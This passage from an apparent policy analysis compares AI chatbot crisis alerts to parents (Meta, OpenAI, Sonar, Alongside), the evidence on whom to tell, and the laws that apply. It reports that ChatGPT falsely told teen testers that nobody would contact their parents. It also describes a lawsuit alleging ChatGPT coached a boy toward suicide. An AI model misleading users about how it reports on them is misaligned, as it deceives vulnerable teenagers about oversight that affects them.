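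Those reports concern a different danger and probably come from different software, so we can't use them to estimate how many parent alerts would be wrong. But they do show that when a company doesn't sort its reports, the police have to. Meta's July wording allows it to end its review once it is satisfied with its detection. If it did, parents would have to identify mistaken alerts without being able to read the chat, whereas a detective can get a warrant and read the reported material.

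Cost would be a weak reason to end human review. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 11,335 flags in the example would take about 945 hours. Even if that many came in every week, 24 full-time reviewers could handle them for each million supervised teenagers. Finding qualified reviewers and looking after them while they read such messages all day would be harder than paying them.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

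Meta's preference for false alarms over misses is easy to defend for a single family but harder across many. If 25% of alerts are right, Meta sends three false alarms for every true alert, so the average true alert has to do more good than three false ones do harm. That seems quite likely if most false alarms end in a slightly embarrassing conversation, and less likely if many make teenagers stop confiding. If 12% of alerts are right, the average true alert would have to outweigh more than seven false ones.

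In February Meta warned that too many needless search alerts would make them less useful, and the same applies to chat alerts. Meta also promised then to err on the side of caution, so the warning doesn't rule out alerting parents in ambiguous cases. But Meta hasn't said how many false alarms would be too many.

In February, Meta described the danger of alert fatigue, in which people who have received several false alarms stop taking the next one seriously. Because of this, lowering the alert threshold could identify more teenagers at risk but help fewer of them. In the example above, a stricter review sends about 1,280 true alerts and the looser rule sends 1,350, a gain of 5%. If the extra false alarms led parents to ignore even one in fifteen true alerts, fewer parents would act than under the stricter rule.

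Parents probably wouldn't tire of the alerts quickly. Most parents in the MMGuardian survey had already received many alerts and still opened the latest one within minutes. But they were paying for the service, and the survey left out unconcerned parents, who would include those already tired of the alerts. Most parents supervising an Instagram account would get far fewer alerts. The greater risk for them may be hearing from friends or the news that the alerts are usually wrong, and then dismissing the first one they receive.

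Missed cases can also mislead parents. A father who knows about the alerts may assume that his daughter is all right if he doesn't get one. On the assumptions in the first table, only about 8% of supervised teenagers at risk would have a parent who read an alert. If his daughter's initial risk was 1%, the absence of an alert would lower it only to about 0.92%. When parents set up supervision, Meta could tell them that a teenager may be at risk even if they receive no alert.

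A count of the alerts would not show how many teenagers Meta misses. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, made a similar criticism of Meta's published reports on harmful content, saying they measure Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. To estimate the misses, clinicians would have to read some of the chats that the software did not flag. If they chose at random, in the example with 0.15% at risk, they would find only one or two missed teenagers for every 10,000 whose chats they read. They would probably find more, and intrude on fewer teenagers, by reading the chats that the software came closest to flagging.

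## How else could a chatbot company bring in an adult?

The only adult Meta's software alerts is the supervising parent, and Meta has not announced that it will tell the teenager first. OpenAI, by contrast, lets adults choose who is told about a crisis, and staff at one app used in American schools phone a guardian while the young person is still in the conversation.

### ChatGPT's parent notifications

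OpenAI introduced its parental notifications in September 2025, more than nine months before Meta's chat alerts, and the two systems work similarly. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, software flags a worrying chat, and trained staff review it. If the reviewers are concerned, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text or push notification, unless the parent has opted out.

Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents don't see any of the conversation, and OpenAI alerts them about self-harm only if reviewers identify a serious concern. Meta also alerts parents about ambiguous chats. The two thresholds may be closer in practice, since one OpenAI notice told a parent only that a prompt "may be related to suicide or self-harm".

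OpenAI has also extended the notifications to eating disorders and to cases where it permanently closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence. This will alert more parents to a real danger, but it will also give more teenagers a reason to hold something back.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, and the safety notifications stop. So if a girl unlinks her account before confiding in ChatGPT, her mother may guess that something has changed but won't be told what.

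Teenagers have some say in which parent gets the notifications, because they can send the invitation themselves and can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. A boy who is afraid of his stepfather could invite his mother first, though this would not help much if his stepfather insisted on taking her place.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, introduced parental controls similar to OpenAI's in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Such controls don't necessarily include crisis alerts. That October, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. In November 2025, Google offered teen accounts with parental supervision for its Gemini chatbot, while Anthropic's terms required Claude users to be adults, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025).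 A company that excludes teenagers doesn't have to decide whom to alert about them, but some teenagers will lie about their age or move to a less careful service.

### Do the notifications arrive?

OpenAI's notifications have often come late or not at all, as the test results in the table show. The 2025 result comes from Common Sense Media (2025), and the last three rows come from its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* (Nelson, 2026) describes the test by Andrea Nelson of BrightCanary, a company that sells monitoring software to parents.

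| Test | Accounts and messages | Notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, published October 2025 | Messages about suicide or self-harm | Often more than 24 hours later |
| Nelson, published January 2026 | One linked account for a 13-year-old, tested over several weeks | None |
| Common Sense Media, July–August 2026 | One linked account for a 13-year-old, 990 prompts | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
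| Common Sense Media, August–September 2026 | Another linked account for a 13-year-old, 450 prompts | Two, each within an hour |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | More than a dozen new linked accounts, with conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | None |

Nelson's result is weak evidence by itself, because she tested a single account and her article ends by recommending her company's product. Common Sense Media has less reason to exaggerate. OpenAI consulted the group about the parental controls, and the group called them a good starting point at launch. It now wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safety features work.

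OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards, in August 2026. At the launch, the company said that full-time employees review all flagged content and that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The two notifications that arrived within an hour came after this launch, so OpenAI can meet its target at least some of the time.

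The failure on new accounts is more worrying, because the testers had explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Common Sense Media concludes that the notifications depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If that is right, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could write that she wants to die, and her parents might not be notified.

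The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the notifications failed. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications can go out. Common Sense Media then found that some of its test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for more, but it did not say how many, so the waiting period explains only some of the missing notifications. Only two long-used accounts produced any notifications, which is too few to show that their history was the reason.

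Dividing the number of notifications by the number of prompts would also be unfair, since a parent needs only one message about a bad evening. But the testers kept raising the same subjects after each of the two notifications sent after the August launch, and neither was followed by another. A parent who had dealt with the first might not hear about a relapse.

Those notifications also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a father who reads one at breakfast can't tell whether his son was in danger last night or three days ago. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to include the time, which would help the father a great deal while revealing very little about the chat.

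ChatGPT has also misled teenagers about the notifications. In September 2026, it told a tester using a linked account for a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents. Nelson had received similar replies, including "No one is going to read this and contact your parents." A teenager could confide in ChatGPT because of such an assurance and then find that OpenAI had told her mother. Therapists who tell parents without permission have usually explained beforehand that they might. OpenAI could fix this by training ChatGPT to describe the notifications accurately, but some teenagers would then confide less.

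Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that he wanted figures on how many chats OpenAI reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. He also suggested trying such features with a smaller group first, to see whether teenagers end up better off. A trial would delay the notifications for other families, but it could show whether telling parents helps, which none of these tests could.

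### An adult the user chooses

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user choose another adult, such as a friend or relative, to be told about a crisis. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and either person can end the arrangement later.

If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to begin. Trained staff then review the case, ideally in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a link to advice, but no details of the chat.

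Trusted Contact users must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and so must their contacts. A 17-year-old whose account is linked to a parent therefore has neither a choice of another adult nor a promise of a warning, but can have both at 18.

There are reasons to treat teenagers differently. A 14-year-old might choose an adult who is exploiting her, and OpenAI would have no easy way to find out. Even a kind aunt may not be able to arrange treatment or lock a cabinet in someone else's house. The aunt would often have to tell the parents anyway, so they would get the message later. Requiring parents to approve the choice could keep out a dangerous adult, but it would also let an abusive parent reject a safe one.

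### The Youth-Nominated Support Team trial

The best evidence for letting teenagers choose the adult comes from a 2019 paper by King, Arango and colleagues. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* followed up 448 young people who had joined a randomised trial after being hospitalised for suicide risk. The trial enrolled patients aged 13 to 17 at two American psychiatric hospitals between 2002 and 2005, according to MDedge's *Youth Suicide Intervention and Reduced Mortality*. All had thought about or attempted suicide in the previous four weeks.

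One group received the usual treatment. Patients in the other group received it too, and chose adults from their family, school or community to support them. Each patient chose between three and four adults on average, and parents had to approve the choices, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Staff trained the adults, who then kept in regular contact with the young person for three months. Staff phoned the adults every week during that time to support them, according to Social Programs That Work's *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II*.

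After 11 to 14 years, two people in the support-team group had died, compared with 13 in the usual-treatment group. If the groups were about the same size, the death rates were roughly 1% and 6%. The difference was statistically significant. Nobody left the programme because of adverse effects.

This is a remarkable result for three months of support, but it may be too good to be true. The study counted deaths from any cause, not only suicide. Social Programs That Work warns that the result could be a false positive, because the researchers had not chosen mortality as a main outcome in advance and false positives are more likely when a study examines several outcomes. SPRC's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* adds that 15 deaths are too few for firm conclusions. King and colleagues themselves say that other researchers need to repeat the study and find out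 how the programme might work.

A later review, *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, suggests that would be hard. It combined 24 trials of various therapies, with 3,470 adolescents in total. Six of those who received the therapies died, as did 15 in the comparison groups, and there was no significant overall difference in mortality. Deaths are so uncommon, even in this high-risk group, that a convincing trial would have to be very large or last many years.

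The programme trained its adults and called them each week, and they were already in touch with the young person before the next crisis. An aunt who just gets a notification at 11 p.m. would have no such preparation or support. But the trial shows that many suicidal teenagers can name adults whom their parents also accept. A chatbot company could copy this by asking a supervised teenager and her parent to agree on a second adult when they link their accounts. This would cost the company little, but the teenager would have to raise the possibility of a crisis with her parent in advance.

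### Warning the teenager and telling a parent together

Meta could adapt the warning in Trusted Contact for teenagers. When its software flags a chat, Meta AI could tell the teenager that a parent may get an alert, ask whether home is safe, and offer to help her write to the parent first. She might then send her mother a short message herself, and the alert could follow a little later to make sure her mother had seen it. The survey by Fox and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to go better than an alert sent without her agreement.

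A drawback of the warning is that it gives a teenager time to harm herself before an adult arrives, or to take back what she said. In one Common Sense Media test of ChatGPT, the tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then wrote that it was a joke. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory but still recommended talking to an adult. Many teenagers would cancel an alert if they could do it that easily.

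A short delay might be a reasonable compromise when there is no sign of immediate danger. Meta could give the teenager 30 minutes to tell her parent in her own way, which is less than the hour OpenAI allows itself. If she says she has a plan for that night, Meta should alert her parent immediately. Meta would sometimes misjudge the danger, and a mistaken delay could be fatal.

### Bringing a person into the conversation

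Sonar and Alongside, two mental-health apps that American schools provide to pupils, involve people much more quickly. Researchers simulated crises in both apps between January and April 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*. With each app, someone phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

Young people who use Sonar always write to a human coach, while AI suggests replies and flags concerns. In simulated crises involving disordered eating or psychosis, the coach told the young person that staff were contacting a guardian and stayed in the conversation. Staff can also decide that calling a parent would be inappropriate, which matters most in violent homes. If they can't reach any emergency contact, they notify the local authorities.

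On Alongside, pupils talk to a chatbot. When the risk seems high, the chatbot asks them a set of questions and alerts school staff. It tells them that the counsellor will see their answers but not the earlier chat, and asks whether they want to add a message.

| System | What triggers contact | Who hears | Who chose that person | What they learn | Is the young person told first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
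| Meta's parent alerts | A possible risk, including in ambiguous chats | Supervising parent | Parent and teenager, by agreeing to supervision | That there may be a risk, with advice | No warning announced |
| ChatGPT's parent notifications | A serious concern, after human review | Linked parent or guardian | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | The type of concern, with advice | No warning described, and wrong answers in tests |
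| Trusted Contact, for adults only | A serious concern, after human review | One chosen adult | The user | The general reason, with advice | Yes |
| Sonar | A coach's judgement that there is a crisis | School and emergency contact | Usually the guardian on the school's records | An explanation by phone | Yes, in the tests |
| Alongside | Signs of elevated risk in the chat | School staff, who can involve a guardian | The school | Answers to set questions | Yes |

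These apps make mistakes too. Alongside rated at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk, so a counsellor relying on its dashboard could have missed a pupil in danger. Sonar's coaches might come to approve whatever the AI suggests. Common Sense Media used only one test account for Sonar and three for Alongside, too few to show how reliably staff respond on a busy night.

Meta would find it difficult to copy either system. Sonar serves about 25,000 young people and Alongside about 100,000, and both can rely on schools that know the pupil and have a guardian's phone number. Meta has far more users and knows less about their families. Many pupils also won't want their school to know.

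A company without such links could connect the teenager to a crisis counsellor in the same chat. She could talk without dialling a number and without her parents hearing about it straight away. The counsellor could ask whether she had a plan to harm herself and what home was like before deciding whether anyone else needed to know, which would involve much less guesswork than Meta's review.

The main cost is staff. In the earlier example with 0.15% of teenagers at risk, strict review left about 2,280 cases for every million supervised teenagers. If that many arose each week and each conversation took half an hour, counsellors would spend about 1,140 hours a week on them, which is full-time work for 29 people. The company would need more staff to cover nights and busy periods. Meta could afford this, but crisis services may struggle to find and train enough people.

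Some teenagers will refuse to talk to a counsellor, just as some ignore a helpline number. A live transfer makes it easier to accept help, so more teenagers might agree to talk, but the benefit is uncertain. A counsellor who loses contact with a teenager in danger still has to decide whether to call a parent or the police.

### Alerting only when the danger is imminent

A company could also alert parents only when a teenager may attempt suicide very soon, which would be closer to how many therapists work. Fewer families would get false alarms, and a teenager who wanted to talk about passing thoughts of death would have less reason to stay silent.

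However, the company might find out too late. Suicidal crises can come on so fast that even a notification within OpenAI's one-hour target could arrive after an attempt. A parent who hears earlier about less urgent thoughts has time to make the home safer. If Meta raised its threshold, it would need to review chats much faster, and it would still miss teenagers who hide a plan.

To reserve alerts for imminent danger, a company would also have to find out how close the danger is, usually by having its chatbot ask whether the user is safe. ChatGPT seems to have become worse at this. Common Sense Media looked at its replies to prompts that experts thought needed a crisis referral. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, virtually all of them included at least one question, often about the user's safety. Afterwards, only 13% did. The teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have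 changed the underlying model in the meantime.

### Calling emergency services

When OpenAI launched parent notifications in September 2025, it said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. Chief executive Sam Altman had already said it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities in such a case, but the company had not published a written policy, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI's current guide to parental controls tells parents to call emergency services themselves if someone may be in immediate danger.

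An emergency call may be the only option that works in time for a teenager who is alone and has already hurt herself. It can bring an ambulance crew to treat her, which a parent alert can't do. It also reaches teenagers who have no linked parent or who fear their parent.

A welfare check, in which police officers visit someone to check on their safety, can do harm. A frightened teenager may see it as a punishment, particularly if officers take her to hospital against her will. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, fear of hospital was a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts. Teenagers of colour may have more to fear from officers, and the Center for Democracy and Technology linked school monitoring to more police encounters for them. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how often welfare checks go wrong. Meta's referrals from Facebook and Instagram show only that a company can make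 them in large numbers.

The company also has to know where the teenager is, and an error could send officers to the wrong home. Even with a correct address, false alarms do much more harm when police respond to them. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of the 2,280 cases left after strict review involved teenagers who were not at risk. If each case led to a welfare check instead of a message to a parent, officers would visit those 1,000 teenagers unnecessarily, so an emergency call needs a much higher threshold than a parent alert.

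## What does the law require or allow?

As of early December 2026, no national law in the US, UK, Canada or Australia, where the chat alerts launched, appears to require a chatbot company to tell a parent about a teenager's suicidal statements. Some US states require companies to refer the user to a crisis service. The law does little to stop a company from telling a parent, particularly when the teenager has agreed to supervision, so Meta has largely been free to set its own rules.

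### State laws in America

The best-known chatbot law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can't offer a companion chatbot in California unless it has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or mentions self-harm, the company must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line.

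This applies to users of any age. Companies have extra duties towards users they know are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break, but they don't have to contact a parent, even if the minor is suicidal.

California's companion chatbot law probably covers Meta AI. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) gives ChatGPT, another general-purpose chatbot, as an example of what the law covers.

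From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from the reports. The first count should cover 2026, the year the alerts began. It won't show how many of the users were teenagers, how many parents got an alert, or whether teenagers confided less after July 2026. It would still be more than Meta has published about the alerts.

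Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family might have a claim if a chatbot never gave their son a helpline number, but not simply because nobody called them.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals but not parental notice. Other states may go further. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned that companies could soon face rules that vary by state. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) attributes the states' push to inaction in Congress.

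### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would regulate teenagers' use of chatbots, and they treat parents very differently.

| Bill | Latest step | Telling a parent |
|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 | Required if a minor expresses suicidal ideation |
| CHATBOT Act | Approved by a Senate committee, 5 August 2026 | Required if the accounts are linked |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Approved by the same committee, 5 August 2026 | Required on linked accounts, at least before the committee amended it |
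| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee, 30 April 2026 | Bans AI companions for minors instead |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Introduced in the House, 9 July 2026 | Sponsors emphasise safety assessments and data protection |

The parental notification provision in the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* has changed. The 2025 version would have required companies to monitor chats for suicidal ideation and send the national suicide helpline's details to both the user and the linked parental account. A parent who received the number without explanation would probably have guessed the reason.

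The *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim, would explicitly require companies that offer chatbots for companionship to notify a parent or guardian "without unreasonable delay" if a minor expressed suicidal ideation. The bill defines this as any dialogue in which a minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide, so one remark would be enough. It doesn't require human review of the chat or a warning to the teenager, and it makes no exception for violent homes. In those respects it is cruder than Meta's system, which at least includes human review for now.

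The bill would reach many more families, though, because a minor would have to provide a parent's or guardian's contact details to open an account. The earlier calculation excluded 160 of the 200 at-risk teenagers who used Meta AI because nobody supervised their accounts, and a rule like this could cover most of them. Some would give a false birth date or a friend's number, and the bill doesn't require the company to check whose number it is.

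Two other provisions could make the chats themselves less helpful. The bill would ban companionship chatbots from giving minors crisis counselling or "de-escalation", and a cautious company might decide that asking a suicidal teenager whether she is safe counts as either. The bill would also bar these chatbots from remembering earlier conversations with a minor, except as needed to comply with the act. Without that memory, a chatbot couldn't take Monday's conversation into account when the same girl writes on Thursday that things are worse.

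The bill, S. 5154, may not apply to Meta AI. It covers chatbots whose primary purpose is to educate or to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Meta could argue that a general-purpose assistant has none of these as its primary purpose, but it would struggle to argue the same about its character chatbots. PolicyRisk's *CHAT Act 2.0* lists the bill as introduced, the first legislative stage.

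The CHATBOT Act, a separate bill, has advanced further. Its sponsor, Ted Cruz, told the Senate Commerce Committee that companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parents of those on a family account, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Meta already does something close to this, but it withholds the teenager's words from parents. The bill would also give parents controls to access and monitor a child's conversations, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*.

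Family accounts would be optional for teenagers, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) says unlinked accounts would stay fixed at the most protective settings. A 17-year-old who wanted looser settings would have to accept the link and the monitoring that comes with it, which makes her agreement much less voluntary. K-12 Dive reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology told the committee the bill raises significant constitutional concerns.

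The Senate Commerce Committee weakened the Youth AI Privacy Act before approving it. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), EPIC particularly regrets the removal of individuals' right to sue. Without that right, a family whose alert never came would depend on a public authority to enforce the law.

The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to a release from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Civil liberties and privacy groups think some of its language is too broad, as The Record reports in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Teenagers could lose access to Meta AI if "AI companion" includes an assistant that will talk about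 feelings; otherwise, the ban would change little about how Meta handles a suicidal teenager.

Fairplay prefers the People-First Chatbot Act, H.R. 9619, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a week before Meta's launch. Fairplay's Brendan Bouffard had helped draft a model for it (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, 2026). A release from Foushee's office, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026), promotes the bill's mandatory safety assessments. The bill would also ban companies from training AI on minors' chat logs, according to MLex's *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'* (2026).

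Any of these bills could stall. In June, the House passed its own package on children's online safety, 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate bills' prospects in the House are uncertain, according to Liu (2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

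### Can an American teenager keep a chat from a parent?

COPPA, the main federal children's privacy law, requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13, and lets the parent ask to see what it has collected. Meta AI is open to people aged 13 and over, so COPPA does not protect most of its teenage users or give their parents a right to see the information collected. A 12-year-old who lies about her age may also go unprotected, because a general-audience service has duties under COPPA only if it knows that a user is under 13.

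According to The Washington Times (2026), the Senate has passed an update called COPPA 2.0. It would extend protection to teenagers up to 16 and let them give consent themselves, which would shift some control away from parents. But a teenager who had agreed to supervision might well have consented to the alerts too.

No federal law gives someone over 13 a general right to keep a chatbot conversation from a parent. Health-privacy rules don't ordinarily apply to chatbots. The Stored Communications Act restricts when companies can disclose the contents of users' messages, but Meta's alerts leave those out. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to disclosure, and Meta is arguably the recipient of anything typed to Meta AI. A parent can read the chat on the teen's phone as well.

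Consumer law may protect teenagers better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a company that promised teenagers secrecy and then alerted their parents would risk such action. ChatGPT falsely assured testers that nobody would contact their parents, which shows how a company could make such a promise unintentionally.

### Canada's Bill C-34

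Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, has not become law. Some coverage said it passed in June 2026, but the official record as of that summer shows only its introduction on 10 June (Parliament of Canada, *C-34*, 2026). The Canadian Press correctly described it in July as still before parliament. The House of Commons debated the bill in October, and its heritage committee planned hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026).

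The key provision is section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). If a user of any age expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to self-harm, the chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction" and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human being. A referral to Canada's 988 line, which is always open, would probably meet these requirements.

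Section 51 doesn't mention parents, but Section 52 would let the government add further measures by regulation, so it could later introduce a duty to tell a parent without a new act of parliament.

The bill's use of the word "interrupt" could conflict with Meta's effort to make Meta AI end these conversations less abruptly. Meta AI might be able to give the referral and then continue the conversation, since the bill doesn't say how long the interruption must last. If regulators read the word strictly, a teenager who had just found the courage to write about self-harm might get a phone number and no further reply.

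Canada's Bill C-34 would very likely cover Meta AI, because it defines a chatbot service by whether people can use it to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. But much depends on regulations that don't exist yet. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) estimates that the rules could take years to come fully into force. The maximum penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for the worst offences.

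Another part of the bill could reduce the number of teens the alerts cover. Designated social media services would have to bar under-16s from holding accounts unless the new regulator exempted the service, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the ban to come before any exemptions. A 14-year-old who lost her Instagram account would also lose its parental supervision. DLA Piper also asks whether the age rules will respect children's autonomy when home or a parent is unsafe, a question that applies at least as strongly to alerts.

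Canada's existing privacy law, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life or health, but the company must then tell the person concerned in writing without delay. Meta may not need this exception, since supervised teenagers have agreed to the link with a parent. If Meta did rely on the exception, it would have to tell the teenager about the alert.

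### Britain, Australia and the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to shield children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the act covers chatbots that work in one of those ways, which left private exchanges with some chatbots outside it. The government said in early 2026 that it would close this gap. Even a wider act of this kind would govern what a chatbot shows a child, not whether a company tells a parent what the child has typed.

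The UK's data-protection code for children applies to services that under-18s are likely to use. If a parent can monitor a child's activity, the service should give the child an obvious sign that this is happening. A notice when the family sets up supervision might satisfy the code, but a notice inside Meta AI would be much safer legally and fairer to the teenager.

British teenagers also have their own right to see their personal data. A company should normally deal directly with a child who understands that right, unless the child authorises a parent to act or letting a parent act is clearly in the child's best interests. A parent therefore can't automatically demand a 16-year-old's chats from Meta. This doesn't make the alerts unlawful, because warning a parent about a suicide risk may well serve the child's interests.

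Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, so the alerts there don't cover younger teenagers. The law penalises companies that don't take reasonable steps to enforce the ban, but not families. It doesn't give parents a right to be told about a chat their 14-year-old has on a service she can still use without an account.

The EU may be the hardest place for Meta to launch the chat alerts. The General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to health information, which probably includes a conclusion that a teenager may be suicidal. A company normally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use such information. A teenager's general agreement to supervision may not be explicit enough.

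Instagram set a precedent in 2020, when it brought its software for detecting posts about suicide and self-harm to the EU. It left out the human reviewers it used elsewhere while it discussed the matter with the Irish data-protection regulator. The search alerts, which reached the EU in May 2026, depend on a count of searches, but the chat alerts depend on staff reading the chat. Meta could ask European teenagers for separate consent, which would also warn them. Dropping the staff review would avoid asking for consent but send parents many more false alarms.

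The European Commission is also pressing Meta to do more for parents. In preliminary findings in July, it criticised Meta's parental controls and accused Facebook and Instagram of failing to reduce the risks of addictive design, as Brunskill notes. More alerts would not address the complaint about addictive design.

### What the lawsuits could change

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his death. Claims Journal reports that a week later, OpenAI announced that it planned to notify parents, and Meta announced that it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide with teenagers. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, dismissed OpenAI's plans as "vague promises to do better". Ryan McBain, who led the surveys of young people's chatbot use, found the plans encouraging but said that without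 enforceable standards, companies were still regulating themselves.

The complaint, which is only one side's case, alleges that OpenAI's software detected a danger. If courts accepted that a company must act on a danger it detects, every chatbot company would have a strong reason to alert someone. Some might prefer to detect less, unless the law also required them to look for signs of danger.

Meta lost two trials in March 2026, neither of which was about a chatbot's failure to warn a parent. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed a $375 million penalty. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million in total to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. That sum is trivial for either company, but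 many other families have brought similar claims. Meta is appealing both verdicts.

The New Mexico case is more relevant to the alerts because a state could again accuse Meta of misleading parents if it advertises a safety feature that often fails. American courts also sometimes hold a company liable for carelessly performing a safety service it volunteered to provide, especially if someone relied on it. A parent who relied on an alert that never came could try this argument, and Meta would have a stronger defense if it had told that parent plainly how much the alerts can miss.

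### What is known about Meta's motives

Meta's stated reason is that it would rather worry some parents needlessly than miss a teenager in danger. The company has also been under pressure. The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how Meta and other chatbot companies assess and reduce harm to children, according to Brunskill, and OpenAI began its own parent notifications that month.

Bouffard's suspicion that Meta wanted good publicity is based on the timing and Meta's record. His statement for Fairplay cites no internal document about the decision. The suspicion is reasonable, but losing the trials can't have prompted the plan, because Meta said in February, a month before either verdict, that chat alerts were coming. Being on trial, the Raine case or OpenAI's example might have prompted it. Even under that pressure, Meta could also have believed that parents ought to know.
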